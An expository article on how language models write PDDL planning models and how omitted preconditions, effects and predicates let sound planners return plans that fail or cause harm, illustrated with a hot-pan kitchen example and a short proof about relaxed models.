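# Hidden assumptions in planning models written by language models

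## Automated planners and the models they rely on

Automated planning is a branch of artificial intelligence concerned with finding a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. A program called a planner finds the sequence using a planning model, which is a written description of the relevant facts about a situation, the available actions, and what each action requires and changes. In *Introduction to AI Planning*, Aiello and Georgievski (2024) trace the field to robotics in about 1966 and the effort to make a wheeled robot, Shakey, autonomous. The Stanford Research Institute developed Shakey's planner, STRIPS, in 1971, and most planners still use its way of writing down actions.

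For decades, experts wrote planning models by hand. Language models now write many of them, usually from a description in plain English. A planner can search such a model correctly and still return a plan that fails or does damage when someone carries it out, because the model leaves out something that matters in the real kitchen, factory or spacecraft.

### States, actions and plans

A *state* is the situation at one moment. Planning models describe states with *predicates*, which are named properties and relations with slots for objects. For example, "hot" has one slot and "on" has two. Filling the slots with objects produces a fact, such as hot(pan) or on(pan, stove). The planner treats a state as the set of facts that hold in it.

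An *action* has *preconditions*, which are the facts that must hold before the agent can take it (some models also allow facts that must not hold). It also has *effects*, which are the facts it makes true (*add effects*) or false (*delete effects*). A *goal* is a set of facts that the user wants to hold at the end, and a *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a state where all the goal facts hold.

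Two rules turn these definitions into something a program can compute. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026), in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, give them in their usual form. An action a is *applicable* in a state s when s contains all of its positive preconditions and none of its negative ones:

prec⁺(a) ⊆ s and prec⁻(a) ∩ s = ∅

Applying it produces the successor state s′:

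s′ = (s ∖ eff⁻(a)) ∪ eff⁺(a)

That is, the new state contains the facts in s with the delete effects removed and the add effects then added. The order matters only if an action both deletes and adds the same fact, which then ends up true. A sequence of actions solves the problem if each action is applicable in the state that the previous one produced, and the last state contains every goal fact.

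A modeller could in principle list every state and every transition between states. Aiello and Georgievski do this for a toy home with a person, a key and a door, which has eight states because it is described by three yes-or-no variables. Twenty such variables would give over a million states. Models therefore use *action schemas*, which have variables in place of particular objects. In a logistics problem with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, a single schema for loading stands for 45 million actions. If the schema omits a precondition, every one of those actions lacks it.

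The standard notation for planning models is the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998) wrote its first manual, *PDDL*, for a planning competition. They meant the language to express the "physics" of a domain without prescribing how a planner should search it. A PDDL model consists of a domain file, which holds the predicates and action schemas, and a problem file, which adds the objects, the initial state and the goal. One domain file can therefore serve any number of problems.

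### A kitchen example

The following kitchen is an invention for illustration. A robot with one hand has to move a hot pan from the stove to a trivet and turn off the burner. The schema for setting the pan down could look like this:

```
(:action put-down-pan
  :parameters (?p - pan ?s - surface)
  :precondition (and (holding ?p) (clear ?s) (heatproof ?s))
  :effect (and (on ?p ?s) (hand-free)
               (not (holding ?p)) (not (clear ?s))))
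```

Words that begin with a question mark are variables, and the word after the hyphen gives the type of object that may fill them. PDDL has no separate list for deletes, so the modeller writes them with "not". The action lets the robot put pan p down on surface s if it is holding p, nothing is on s, and s can withstand heat. Afterwards, p is on s, the hand is free, the robot no longer holds p, and s is no longer clear.

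Two more actions complete the model. Turn-off-burner requires burner-on, deletes it, and adds burner-off. Pick-up-pan requires the pan to be on some surface and the hand to be free. It deletes both facts and adds that the robot holds the pan and the surface is clear. The goal is on(pan, trivet) and burner-off.

Four facts hold from start to finish: hot(pan), clear(counter), heatproof(stove) and heatproof(trivet). The rest of the state changes as the plan runs.

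| State | Action that produced it | The other facts in the state |
|---|---|---|
| s0 | none (initial state) | on(pan, stove), hand-free, burner-on, clear(trivet) |
| s1 | turn-off-burner | on(pan, stove), hand-free, burner-off, clear(trivet) |
| s2 | pick-up-pan, from the stove | holding(pan), clear(stove), burner-off, clear(trivet) |
| s3 | put-down-pan, on the trivet | on(pan, trivet), hand-free, clear(stove), burner-off |

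In s2 the robot holds the pan, and the trivet is clear and heatproof, so all three preconditions of the last action hold and the action is applicable. Applying it removes holding(pan) and clear(trivet) and adds on(pan, trivet) and hand-free, which gives s3. Since s3 contains both goal facts, the sequence is a plan. With the counter in place of the trivet, the action would not be applicable, because heatproof(counter) is not in s2.

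Patrik Haslum's guide *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL* warns that predicates have no intrinsic meaning, apart from the equals sign. A predicate's meaning depends on the actions that can change it and on the instances that the initial state lists as true. For example, no action in this kitchen requires or changes hot(pan), so a modeller could delete it or rename it purple(pan) and the planner would return the same plans. The counter is safe only because put-down-pan requires a heatproof surface for every pan, hot or cold.

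### What a sound planner guarantees

A planner is *sound* if every plan it returns is valid, and *complete* if it finds a plan whenever one exists. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) uses the terms in this sense. Validity here means passing the two rules above. Soundness holds for plans of any length, and a separate program can check each plan by replaying it.

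Whether a plan is valid depends only on the plan and the model. In the kitchen example, the plan is valid because applying the successor rule three times from s0 produces a final set that contains on(pan, trivet) and burner-off. This result does not depend on whether the gripper can lift a full pan or whether a tea towel is lying across the trivet.

The guarantee carries over to the real world only if the model's initial state is true. Each action that is applicable in the model must also be possible in reality, and it must change the facts as its listed effects describe, at least the facts that a later step or the goal depends on. If these conditions hold at every step, the model's state and the real one match to the end, and the plan achieves its goal. Even then, the plan might harm something the model has no predicate for. The search cannot verify any of these conditions because it has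 only the model to work with.

Soundness also doesn't determine which valid plan the planner returns. The kitchen model accepts three orderings: the robot can turn off the burner before it picks up the pan, while holding the pan, or after setting it down. All three plans are equally good under the model, although a cook might care about an open flame with nothing on it.

A modeller can add safety constraints. The 1998 PDDL manual included these as background goals, such as requiring a software agent not to delete files without a tape backup. Under that early rule, a plan could violate a constraint partway through as long as it satisfied the constraint again by the end. PDDL3, a later version, can require a condition to hold throughout the plan. *SafeGen-LLM* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this to specify that no block may ever stand on a fragile block. Planners that support such constraints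 enforce them only within the model, so a modeller can forbid hot pans on tea towels only if someone has thought to include a predicate for tea towels.

Besides what the modeller writes, every classical model carries some assumptions that nobody has to write at all.

The *closed-world assumption* makes every fact absent from the initial state false. In the manual's running example, a user wants a briefcase and a dictionary at the office but a paycheck at home, and the paycheck starts out inside the briefcase. Moving the briefcase moves whatever is in it, so a valid plan has to take the paycheck out first. If the initial state doesn't list the paycheck as being in the briefcase, the planner assumes it isn't there, and the shortest plan just puts the dictionary in the briefcase and takes it to the office. The paycheck then ends up at home in the model but at the office in reality. The assumption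 can also rule out safe actions. If the kitchen counter is granite but nobody listed it as heatproof, the robot will never use it.

Under the *frame assumption*, every fact that an action's effects do not mention stays the same. In the successor rule, these facts are the part of s that neither operation changes. Early logical languages for describing actions had no such default, so a modeller needed a separate axiom for each fact that each action left unchanged, and the number of axioms soon became very large. The frame assumption makes these axioms unnecessary, but it also means that leaving a fact out of an action's effects amounts to asserting that the action does not affect it. A reader of the model cannot tell whether the modeller considered the fact or never thought of it.

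Classical models also give each action exactly one outcome in a given state, so the gripper never slips. Only the agent's own actions change anything. Aiello and Georgievski describe the system as staying in the same state until someone applies another action. Nobody else walks into the kitchen, and because the model has no explicit time, a hot pan doesn't cool by itself.

Extensions of PDDL relax each of these assumptions. A domain can declare an open world, and later dialects add probabilistic effects, events at fixed times and continuous processes such as cooling. But a modeller has to know when an extension is needed and find a planner that accepts it. According to Haslum's guide, most planners support only the STRIPS subset of PDDL or a small extension of it.

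### From text to execution

Writing a good planning model takes someone who knows both the domain and the planning notation. *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning* (Liu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) describes the manual process as slow and dependent on expertise, and Fan and colleagues add that the resulting models are brittle when the environment varies. Language models were trained on a lot of text about everyday actions, and probably a fair amount of PDDL as well. *LLMs as Planning Modelers* (Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise, 2025) surveys about 80 papers and reports that use language models to build planning models.

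The early case for this arrangement rested just as much on what language models did badly. Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, split planning into two jobs: knowing which actions exist and what they require and change, and arranging those actions so that they achieve every goal and no step undoes another. They gave GPT-4 full descriptions of several domains, and on average about 12 percent of the plans it produced worked. On Blocksworld, a standard exercise in restacking blocks, the figure was 34 percent with one worked example in the prompt. It fell to 4 percent when they replaced the names of actions and objects with misleading words, a change that makes no difference to a classical planner. It therefore seemed sensible to let the language model do the first job and the planner the second.

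The gap on the second job, finding a plan, has since closed. Corrêa and colleagues gave newer language models 360 new tasks in the style of the 2023 International Planning Competition. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of them, and the best classical planner, limited to 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task, solved 234. GPT-3.5 solved none. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 when random strings replaced all names. Two parts of the 2023 argument still hold. Classical planners use less computation, needing only one processor core and typically finishing within seconds, and they guarantee valid plans. A language model's plan may be invalid, so Corrêa and colleagues had to check every one with a validator. Their result also doesn't address the first job, writing the model, because each prompt included a ready-made PDDL model of the task. If that model is faulty, a language model that plans well from it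 has the same problem as a classical planner.

In outline, the systems that hand the first job to a language model form a chain:

description in words → language model → planning model → planner → plan → execution

A person describes the task and the actions. The language model turns the description into a domain file, a problem file or both, and a planner searches for a plan. If it finds one, a robot or a software agent carries it out. Many systems add a loop that sends the planner's errors back to the language model for revision. In Liu and colleagues' system, the loop ends as soon as one planner finds any plan for a single sample problem. Such a loop can reveal that a model is unusable, but neither it nor any other step between the description and the agent's first action checks the model against the world.

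The planning model need not be written in PDDL. *TESS* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for household tasks in which a language model writes two Python functions for each type of action. One checks whether the action's preconditions hold, and the other updates a graph of the objects in a simulated home and the relations between them. A search then uses these functions much as it would use a PDDL file. Xu and colleagues note that, given a reliable world model, such a search can in theory guarantee a correct and even optimal plan. In their tests, the system completed 85 percent of tasks on the easiest of three test sets and 71 percent on the one with unfamiliar objects. The failures can come from any part of the system, including the steps that translate the instruction into a goal and explore the home.

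Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, do something similar for games. A language model turns the rules and some sample play into a Python program, and a planner runs the program to search for good moves. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) explains the appeal of generated code over asking a language model to predict each next state. The program computes every transition the same way each time, and people can inspect and replay it. Lehrach and colleagues say their planner avoids illegal moves, but that this is "contingent on the correctness of the synthesized model". The same condition applies to PDDL.

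## What a planning model can leave out

A planning model can include something false, such as an effect that never happens. It can also have an *omission*, which is something that matters to an action in the world but is missing from the model. Researchers on common-sense reasoning named the main kinds of omission between the late 1960s and the late 1980s.

An omission is *permissive* if it lets the planner accept plans that would fail or do harm in the world, and *restrictive* if it makes the planner reject plans that would work. Modellers tend to notice restrictive omissions because the planner returns no plan.

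### Missing preconditions

The *qualification problem* is that nobody can list every condition an action needs to succeed. McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) gives the example of crossing a river in a rowboat. The oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and fit each other. Anyone can think of more requirements, and the rule for using a rowboat becomes almost impossible to apply long before the list is complete. In *Reasoning About Action II*, Ginsberg and Smith discuss a more familiar example of McCarthy's, in which a car won't start with a potato in its tailpipe, though no driver checks for one. They point out that STRIPS needs every such condition written out. PDDL has the same requirement.

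The original task's goal is to have the pan on the trivet and the burner off. If the kitchen version omits heatproof(?s) from the preconditions of put-down-pan, the shortest plans for this task are still the same three orderings, so a modeller who tested only this task would not notice the missing precondition.

Suppose a second, cold pan stands on the trivet, and the goal requires only a clear stove, a burner that is off and a free hand. The shortest plan turns off the burner, picks up the hot pan and sets it on the counter, which takes three actions and burns the counter. A harmless plan moves the cold pan to the counter first, then puts the hot one on the trivet, but it takes five actions, so a planner looking for the shortest plan won't choose it. The original schema rejects both plans, because it requires a heatproof surface even for a cold pan. A better precondition would be "the surface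 is heatproof or the pan is cold", which leaves the five-action plan as the shortest.

Missing preconditions also differ in what happens when the agent acts anyway. Thielscher, in *The Qualification Problem* (2001), separates *strong* qualifications, which make an action impossible, from *weak* ones, which allow the action but change its expected effects. A jammed gripper is a strong qualification. The robot fails to lift the pan and can report the failure. A full pan too heavy for the grip might be a weak one, since the robot lifts it and then drops it. Weak qualifications are usually worse for safety, because the harm may be the first sign of trouble.

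### Missing effects

Early logical languages needed separate axioms for the facts that an action leaves unchanged. *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969) posed the *frame problem*, which is how to do without these axioms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, a modeller needs almost M × N of them for M actions and N properties. The kitchen model has three action schemas and eight predicates, which makes 24 pairs. The actions change ten of those, so a logician would need at least 14 extra axioms, including one that turning off the burner doesn't move the pan.

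Nilsson and Fikes (1970) avoided these axioms by adopting the frame assumption in *STRIPS*, a technical note written while the planner was still under construction. Fikes and Nilsson (1971) published the system under the same title. In 1991 Raymond Reiter gave the assumption a compact logical form, which amounts to the successor rule of classical planning applied to one fact at a time.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical frame problem as more or less solved. The solution specifies what a program should infer from a list of effects, but it doesn't help make that list complete.

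The simplest case is a direct effect that the modeller forgot. Suppose put-down-pan no longer deletes clear(?s). The trivet then remains clear in the model after the robot sets a pan on it. Given two hot pans and one trivet, the planner will put the second pan on top of the first.

Indirect effects are harder to foresee. The *ramification problem* is the difficulty of recording everything an action changes, including changes that depend on how other things are arranged. *Reasoning About Action Using a Possible Models Approach* (Winslett, 1988) describes it as the dual of the frame problem, which is the difficulty of determining which facts remain true after an action. In an example from Ginsberg and Smith, a living room has two ventilation ducts in the floor. If a plant already stands on one duct, moving a bookcase onto the other makes the room stuffy, although stuffiness has no obvious connection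 to moving furniture.

Suppose a fire blanket hangs behind the trivet in the kitchen, and anything on the trivet blocks access to it. The model contains the fact reachable(blanket), which the action fetch-blanket requires. Setting a pan on the trivet should delete that fact. But put-down-pan is a schema for surfaces in general, and its author had no reason to think about blankets, so the schema leaves the fact in place. The planner can therefore return a plan that puts the hot pan on the trivet and relies on fetching the blanket later.

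Nilsson and Fikes had already noticed that a modeller cannot always name every fact an action should delete. In their example, a program works out from the positions of two boxes that they are next to each other, and stores this as a new fact. If one box moves, the stored fact must be deleted too. They handled this by separating basic facts from derived ones and tying each derived fact to the basic facts it depends on. Later versions of PDDL allow something similar, so a modeller could write one rule that uses what is on the trivet to derive whether the blanket is reachable. This saves the modeller from handling reachability separately in each action, but leaving the rule out introduces the fault into all of them.

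Some facts change without the agent doing anything. Suppose the pan on the lit burner holds oil, and the robot also has to empty the dishwasher. The model allows the robot to empty the dishwasher before turning off the burner, and meanwhile the oil heats up and catches fire. The effects listed for each action are correct, but the assumption that nothing happens between actions is false.

Whether a change counts as an indirect effect or a separate event is partly a matter of choice. *The Ramification Problem* (2000) proposes, as an informal guide, that one state transition should cover whatever happens until some agent has a chance to intervene. By this test, if the robot sets a pan down half over the edge of the counter, the fall is an effect of put-down-pan, because nobody can act before the pan lands. When oil takes ten minutes to ignite, the ignition is a separate event, since somebody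 could turn off the burner first.

A missing precondition and a missing effect can also be two descriptions of the same gap. Ginsberg and Smith consider the constraint that two objects cannot occupy the same place. If a robot tries to move a block to an occupied spot, the constraint alone doesn't determine whether the move fails or the arm knocks the other block aside. Similarly, a potato might stop a car engine but is very unlikely to stop a space shuttle. In the kitchen, a modeller can protect the counter by requiring a heatproof surface, or by listing scorched(counter) as an effect and adding a goal that forbids it. The terms "missing precondition" and "missing effect" therefore describe how one would repair the model as much as what is wrong with it.

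### Missing predicates and objects

Ginsberg and Smith break the qualification problem into three difficulties. The model's language may be unable to express a condition, there may be too many conditions to write down, or checking them all may take too much computation. They address the last two and explicitly set aside the first.

In the kitchen version, the model lacks the predicate heatproof, the precondition that uses it, and the two initial facts that the stove and the trivet are heatproof. A reviewer who spots the danger could repair put-down-pan in one line if the predicate existed, but must instead add the predicate first and then decide which surfaces are heatproof. A user also cannot write a general constraint against putting hot pans on surfaces like the counter, because the model has no property that distinguishes those surfaces from the trivet. A constraint that names the counter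 would not protect the wooden table next to it.

A predicate in the model can be too coarse. If heatproof covers both a cork mat and an iron trivet, the model treats them alike, and a pan straight from a very hot oven may char the cork. A predicate can also be too broad for the frame assumption, which works only if most facts stay the same when something happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Switching off the fridge then changes a fact about every particle in the universe. A single fact, safe(kitchen), is a bad way to cover all hazards, since almost any action might change it and few effect lists will include it.

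Models can lack objects and actions as well. McCarthy illustrates this with the puzzle of three missionaries and three cannibals who must cross a river in a boat that holds two. Someone proposes walking to a bridge half a mile upstream, and points out that the puzzle doesn't rule one out. He then objects to the official solution because the boat might leak. Omitting a bridge that exists is restrictive, because the planner misses a route that would work, while omitting a leak is permissive, because the planner accepts a plan that would fail when the boat sinks.

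### Why planner success cannot reveal many omissions

For a large class of models, dropping preconditions or delete effects never makes a solvable task unsolvable. The proof is short and uses only the two rules for applying actions.

Take a fuller model and a weaker one with the same actions, initial state and goal. All preconditions and goals are positive, meaning that they require facts to be true and never require them to be false. Each action a has the same add effects in both models. The weaker model, marked with a prime, may lack some of the preconditions and delete effects:

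prec′(a) ⊆ prec(a) and eff⁻′(a) ⊆ eff⁻(a)

The claim is that every plan for the fuller model is also a plan for the weaker one.

Let s₀, s₁, …, sₙ be the states that a plan passes through in the fuller model, and t₀, t₁, …, tₙ the states that the same actions produce in the weaker one. The proof shows by induction that sᵢ ⊆ tᵢ at every step, and that each action is applicable in the weaker model. At the start, s₀ = t₀. Now suppose sᵢ ⊆ tᵢ, and let a be the next action. Since a is applicable in the fuller model, sᵢ contains all its preconditions, so

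prec′(a) ⊆ prec(a) ⊆ sᵢ ⊆ tᵢ

and a is applicable in the weaker model too. Next, take any fact in sᵢ₊₁. If a added it, then a adds it in the weaker model as well. Otherwise the fact was in sᵢ and a did not delete it. In that case it is also in tᵢ, and the weaker model, which has no extra deletes, keeps it. Hence sᵢ₊₁ ⊆ tᵢ₊₁. At the end, the goal is contained in sₙ and therefore in tₙ, which completes the proof.

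The weaker model accumulates facts, and none of its conditions requires a fact to be absent. Dropping a fact from the goal is permissive for the same reason.

Planner designers know well what happens when delete effects are ignored. Helmert and Röger (2025), in *Planning and Optimization D2. Delete Relaxation*, teach it as the relaxation lemma. Hoffmann (2005) credits ignoring delete lists with the best running times among planners of the day, on tasks far larger than earlier general-purpose planners could handle. Such a planner estimates the distance to the goal by treating all delete lists as empty, then uses the estimate to guide a search in the real model. This does no damage because the search still checks every step against the full delete lists. If the model itself omits the delete effects, the planner has no full lists to check against.

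The result means that a planner's success in solving tasks with a generated model is no evidence against omissions of this sort, because every task that is solvable with the fuller model is also solvable with the weaker one. If anything, success is slightly more likely when preconditions are missing. However, missing preconditions also let more actions apply in each state, so a planner may run out of time on a task that the weaker model makes solvable in principle. A revision loop that ends when a planner finds any plan, such as the one in Liu and colleagues' system, can reward removing a precondition that blocks a plan but never rewards restoring one.

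The shortest plan in the weaker model is also never longer than the shortest plan in the fuller one. If an omission makes a shorter plan possible, a planner that minimises the number of actions will return it. In the task with the cold pan on the trivet, the weaker model still allowed the harmless five-action plan, but the planner returned the one that burnt the counter because it was two actions shorter.

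### Where the result changes

When all conditions are positive, leaving out add effects creates no new plans and can destroy old ones, by the same induction with the inclusion reversed. If pick-up-pan fails to add holding(pan), the robot can never put the pan down, and the planner reports that the task has no solution. The fault appears as soon as somebody tries a task that needs the missing fact, but it can stay hidden until then. If pick-up-pan fails to add clear(stove), the original task still works, and only a later attempt to put something else on the stove fails.

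Harmful effects are often facts that no precondition or goal mentions. Suppose scorched(counter) is such a fact. Adding it to the effects of put-down-pan, or removing it, changes only that fact in the model's states. The set of plans stays the same because the same action sequences remain applicable and reach the same goals. Nothing in the model makes the planner avoid the damage, even if the model lists it correctly.

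A missing predicate either makes the model more permissive or makes no difference, whatever form the conditions take. Erasing a predicate from every state, precondition, effect and goal doesn't affect how the other facts change. The remaining conditions are a subset of the old ones, so every plan that passed before still passes.

Negative preconditions reverse the simple result for effects, making a missing delete effect restrictive and a missing add effect permissive. Suppose the robot can wipe the stove only when burner-on is false. If turn-off-burner lacks its delete effect, burner-on stays true after the burner is turned off, and the robot can never wipe the stove. If an action that lights the burner fails to add burner-on, the planner will have the robot wipe the stove over a live flame.

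Modellers often avoid negative conditions by using a pair of opposite facts, as the kitchen model does with burner-on and burner-off. Each change then needs two entries, one to delete the old fact and one to add the new one. If one entry is missing, the burner ends up both on and off, or neither, which a reader or a program can catch. If both are missing, the resulting state is wrong but consistent, so checking for contradictions won't reveal the error.

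Leaving out a precondition can make a planning model accept extra plans, but it never makes the model reject a plan it would otherwise accept, even if the model has negative conditions. The actions' effects don't change, so each plan passes through the same states and has fewer conditions to meet in them.

| Missing from the model | Kitchen example | Change in the set of plans |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | No heatproof surface needed | Keeps all old plans, may add some |
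| Delete effect, positive conditions only | Trivet stays clear under a pan | Keeps all old plans, may add some |
| Add effect, positive conditions only | Robot never counts as holding the pan | Adds none, may lose some |
| Effect that no condition mentions | Scorched counter | None |
| Delete or add effect, with negative conditions | Burner that never counts as off, or as lit | May add some, lose some or both |
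| Whole predicate | No way to state that a surface is heatproof | Keeps all old plans, may add some |

### Unsafe omissions

Most permissive omissions are not dangerous. For example, if the model leaves out that the gripper needs charging, the robot stops halfway and someone plugs the gripper in. A definition of dangerous omissions has to refer to harm, and to the world as well as the model.

Whether an omission is *unsafe* depends on the safety condition, the set of tasks, and the range of real situations in which the agent will act. An omission is unsafe if, for some task and some situation in that range, the planner can return a plan that breaks the safety condition in the world but not in the model. Adding the missing item must also either rule out that plan or make the breach visible in the model's states. This second requirement ensures that the omission is to blame.

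The definition covers every plan the planner *can* return. A model that yields the harmless plan on one run because of how the planner happened to break a tie is no safer than one that yields the harmful plan.

Under the clause about visibility, leaving the effect scorched(counter) out of put-down-pan is unsafe even though it doesn't affect the search. Without the effect, someone who checks the states along the plan for damage finds none. Listing it leaves the set of plans unchanged, but the last state then contains the damage, and a checker who knows the safety condition will see it.

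*Harmless abstraction.* Every model leaves out almost everything. The kitchen model has no predicate for the colour of the pan, but this omission is not unsafe because it causes no plan to break a safety condition. An omission can become unsafe without anyone editing the model. Leaving out the pan's weight does no harm as long as the robot handles small frying pans, but it becomes unsafe when somebody adds a full stockpot to the list of tasks.

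A robot sets a hot pan on the trivet near the edge of the counter, and two minutes later a small child comes in and reaches for the handle. No fact was false when the robot acted. Thielscher describes the same difficulty with the potato in the tailpipe: even a driver who has checked the tailpipe cannot be sure that it stays clear during the walk to the driver's seat. Under the definition, whether an omission is unsafe depends on the range of situations. A child in the kitchen is an ordinary event for a robot in a family home, so a model with no fact for "within a child's reach" has an unsafe omission there. The same omission is probably not unsafe in a locked restaurant kitchen. Requiring the robot to put hot pans at the back of the counter would repair the model without representing where children go, but the model would still need a predicate for the back of the counter.

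A planning model can leave out a norm that applies in some homes but not others. A kosher kitchen, for example, keeps separate pans for meat and dairy. A robot whose model lacks this distinction could serve one household well and ruin a pan in the next, although the physics is identical in both. The definition takes the safety condition as given, so omitting the meat-or-dairy predicate is unsafe under the kosher household's rules and irrelevant under the other's. Some people would object to calling this a safety issue at all. Studying the pans would not reveal the omission, so the modeller would have to ask the people who live there.

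A plan can be dangerous because its goal is wrong, even when the model includes the relevant facts. Suppose a user asks for a clear stove and a burner that is off, forgetting that the pan contains a half-cooked chicken that somebody will eat. If the model tracks whether food is cooked, its final state contains undercooked(chicken), and anyone who checks for that fact will find it. The fault is therefore in the goal, and the model has no unsafe omission in the sense defined here. Adding more detail about pans and burners would not help. If the model has no fact about whether the food is cooked, both faults are present, and the goal cannot be corrected until that fact is added.

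A restrictive omission can also contribute to harm. If a robot finds no plan for putting out a fire, the fire keeps burning. The definition excludes this case because the planner returns no plan, which at least gives a person or a backup system a signal to act on.

### Whether a model can be complete

The rowboat example leads to an argument that unsafe omissions cannot be prevented by writing a complete model, because no model of an open environment is complete. However long the list of conditions, somebody can think of another one that would make the action fail or do harm. A model is a finite list, so it always leaves out some condition. Thielscher reaches much the same conclusion about moving a block. The block may be stuck to the table, the gripper may jam or the robot may run out of power, and he calls it "usually impossible" to list all the reasons the action might fail in advance.

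The first premise is a generalisation from experience, not a theorem, and it fails in closed settings. In chess, a fixed list of facts determines whether a move is legal. Thielscher notes that Shakey worked in an artificially constrained environment with no outside disturbances. A fenced factory cell might come fairly close to being closed, but kitchens, hospitals and computer networks do not.

Listing more preconditions also causes problems. If "no potato in the tailpipe" is an ordinary precondition, the agent must establish it before every drive. A modeller who states it positively, as tailpipe-clear, also has to record it for every car. The planner will avoid any car without that record, just as it avoids a granite counter that nobody listed as heatproof. A model with ten thousand preconditions per action would usually produce no plan, so a modeller has to leave some out for the agent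 to act at all.

The classical response was to assume by default that nothing is wrong. McCarthy proposed a rule that a boat can cross a river unless something prevents it. He also proposed *circumscription*, a method for concluding that the only obstacles are those that follow from the known facts. For the kitchen, the rule would be that the robot can set a pan on a clear surface unless something is wrong with it. If the robot later learns that the counter is wet or cracked, it withdraws the conclusion that it can set the pan there. The phrase "something is wrong with it" also lets a system record a failure that it cannot explain.

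It turned out to be difficult to make such defaults produce sensible conclusions. In Thielscher's example, a robot glues a block to a table and then tries to lift the block. The sensible conclusion is that the gluing works and the lifting fails, which involves one abnormality. But minimizing the number of abnormalities also allows the opposite conclusion, that the gluing fails and the lifting works, since that involves only one too. His solution is to assume that abnormalities without a cause don't happen. This rules out the second conclusion because nothing would cause the gluing to fail, while the glue would cause the lifting to fail.

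Even a well-behaved default can lead to a wrong conclusion. McCarthy was clear that the conclusion is correct only if the reasoner has taken all relevant facts into account. He observed that in a river-crossing puzzle, everyone agrees that there are no bridges or leaks beyond those the text mentions. Someone at a real river should treat the same conclusion as a hypothesis. Classical PDDL makes the same assumption as the puzzle solver and has no way to mark it as an assumption, although some planners accept a separate list of possible preconditions.

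A better reply to the impossibility argument is that a safe model needs only the conditions relevant to the harms people care about. The definition of an unsafe omission supports this, since it already allows a model to leave out details such as the colour of the pan. Burns, fires, breakages and food poisoning cover much of what can go badly wrong in a kitchen. A modeller can take each harm in turn and ask which actions could cause it, without considering far-fetched dangers such as sea monsters. The reply seems right as far as it goes, but even this narrower task is hard.

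Deciding what is relevant remains hard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with the example of a robot taking a cup out of a cupboard. If its job is to make tea, it matters that someone can now fill the cup. If its job is to clean the cupboard, the patch of shelf that the cup was covering matters. A designer could write rules for which facts matter in which context, but the robot must then recognise the context, which requires further judgements of relevance. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus saw an infinite regress here. One can answer that people also overlook things and manage anyway, so a robot may draw the line somewhere and accept some mistakes. Fodor objects that this leaves open where to draw the line, which was the original question.

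Working backwards from harms has a similar problem. To see that setting a pan on the trivet matters to fire safety, the modeller has to know about the blanket behind it, which is the indirect effect the model left out. A list of harms narrows the search for omissions, but the modeller still needs causal knowledge to finish it.

Human habits are also a poor guide to which conditions a planner needs. Recipes seldom warn against resting a hot pan on a tea towel, because hardly any cook would do it. But a planner that finds the shortest plan will put the pan there if the model allows the towel as a surface and using it saves an action.

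## How language models write planning models and where omissions enter

In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models* (2023), Guan, Valmeekam and colleagues set out a procedure that many later systems broadly follow. They gave GPT-4 a short English description of each robot action, and GPT-4 wrote the action's preconditions and effects in PDDL. A validator checked the syntax, people corrected the content, and a classical planner used the resulting model to search for a plan.

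The tests covered a household robot with 22 actions, a logistics problem with 6, and Tyreworld, a wheel-changing exercise, with 13. The finished models had more than 400 literals, which are predicates or negated predicates in a precondition or effect. Graduate students who knew PDDL found 59 errors in GPT-4's first versions. Three were syntax errors, and the other 56 were factual, such as missing preconditions and effects. GPT-3.5-Turbo made more than 350 errors on the same task.

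GPT-4 corrected all 56 factual errors once people described them in plain English. One message pointed out that the robot can no longer pick up an item after mashing it. The corrections took 59 messages, because a user had to repeat one of them and GPT-4 twice introduced a new error. These messages covered all three domains, although the household model accounted for most of the errors. *Planning in the Dark* (Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn, 2025) later stated incorrectly that an expert had needed 59 iterations for a single domain.

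### From the description to the actions

The prompt in this procedure contains instructions, one or two worked examples from another domain, a description of the setting, a description of a single action, and a list of predicates that GPT-4 can reuse. The list starts empty. GPT-4 returns the action's parameters, preconditions and effects, with an English definition of any new predicate. The program adds the new predicates to the list and moves on to the next action. After the last action, it goes through all the actions again with the full list.

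A planning model can omit a condition because the description it was written from omits it. One of Guan and colleagues' examples says only that an action lets the robot heat food in a microwave. GPT-4 has to supply the rule about metal bowls, and language models are better at translating rules that a text states than at inferring ones it leaves out. Some conditions are missing because nobody would think to state them. For example, even with the corrected household model, the planner occasionally put a knife on a toaster when the knife wasn't needed.

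Later systems differ in how much the description contains. *SPAR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) generates models for drones and allows descriptions that do not spell out every precondition and effect. Liu and colleagues give the name, parameters and effects of each action, but not its preconditions. They had a language model translate reference models into English to produce these descriptions, then checked the text by hand. This makes the test easier than real use in one respect, because whoever prepares the text can compare it with a correct model, which someone describing their own kitchen does not have.

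Omissions can enter next through the list of predicates. When GPT-4 writes an action that takes something out of a cupboard, it may leave out the condition that the cupboard must be open. It then writes the action for opening the cupboard and creates a predicate for being open, which the earlier action can use on the second pass. The second pass helps only if another action introduces the missing predicate. If put-down-pan is the only action in the kitchen for which heat resistance matters, and its description doesn't mention heat, the second pass starts with a list that still lacks a heatproof predicate.

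*Planning in the Dark* avoids some of this variation by supplying a fixed set of predicates for each domain. This makes the generated models easier to compare, but any condition that these predicates cannot express will be missing from all of them.

A language model can omit a condition even when it has the predicate needed to express it. In the household domain, GPT-4 had already created predicates for stacking objects, but its action for picking up an object did not require that nothing be on top of it.

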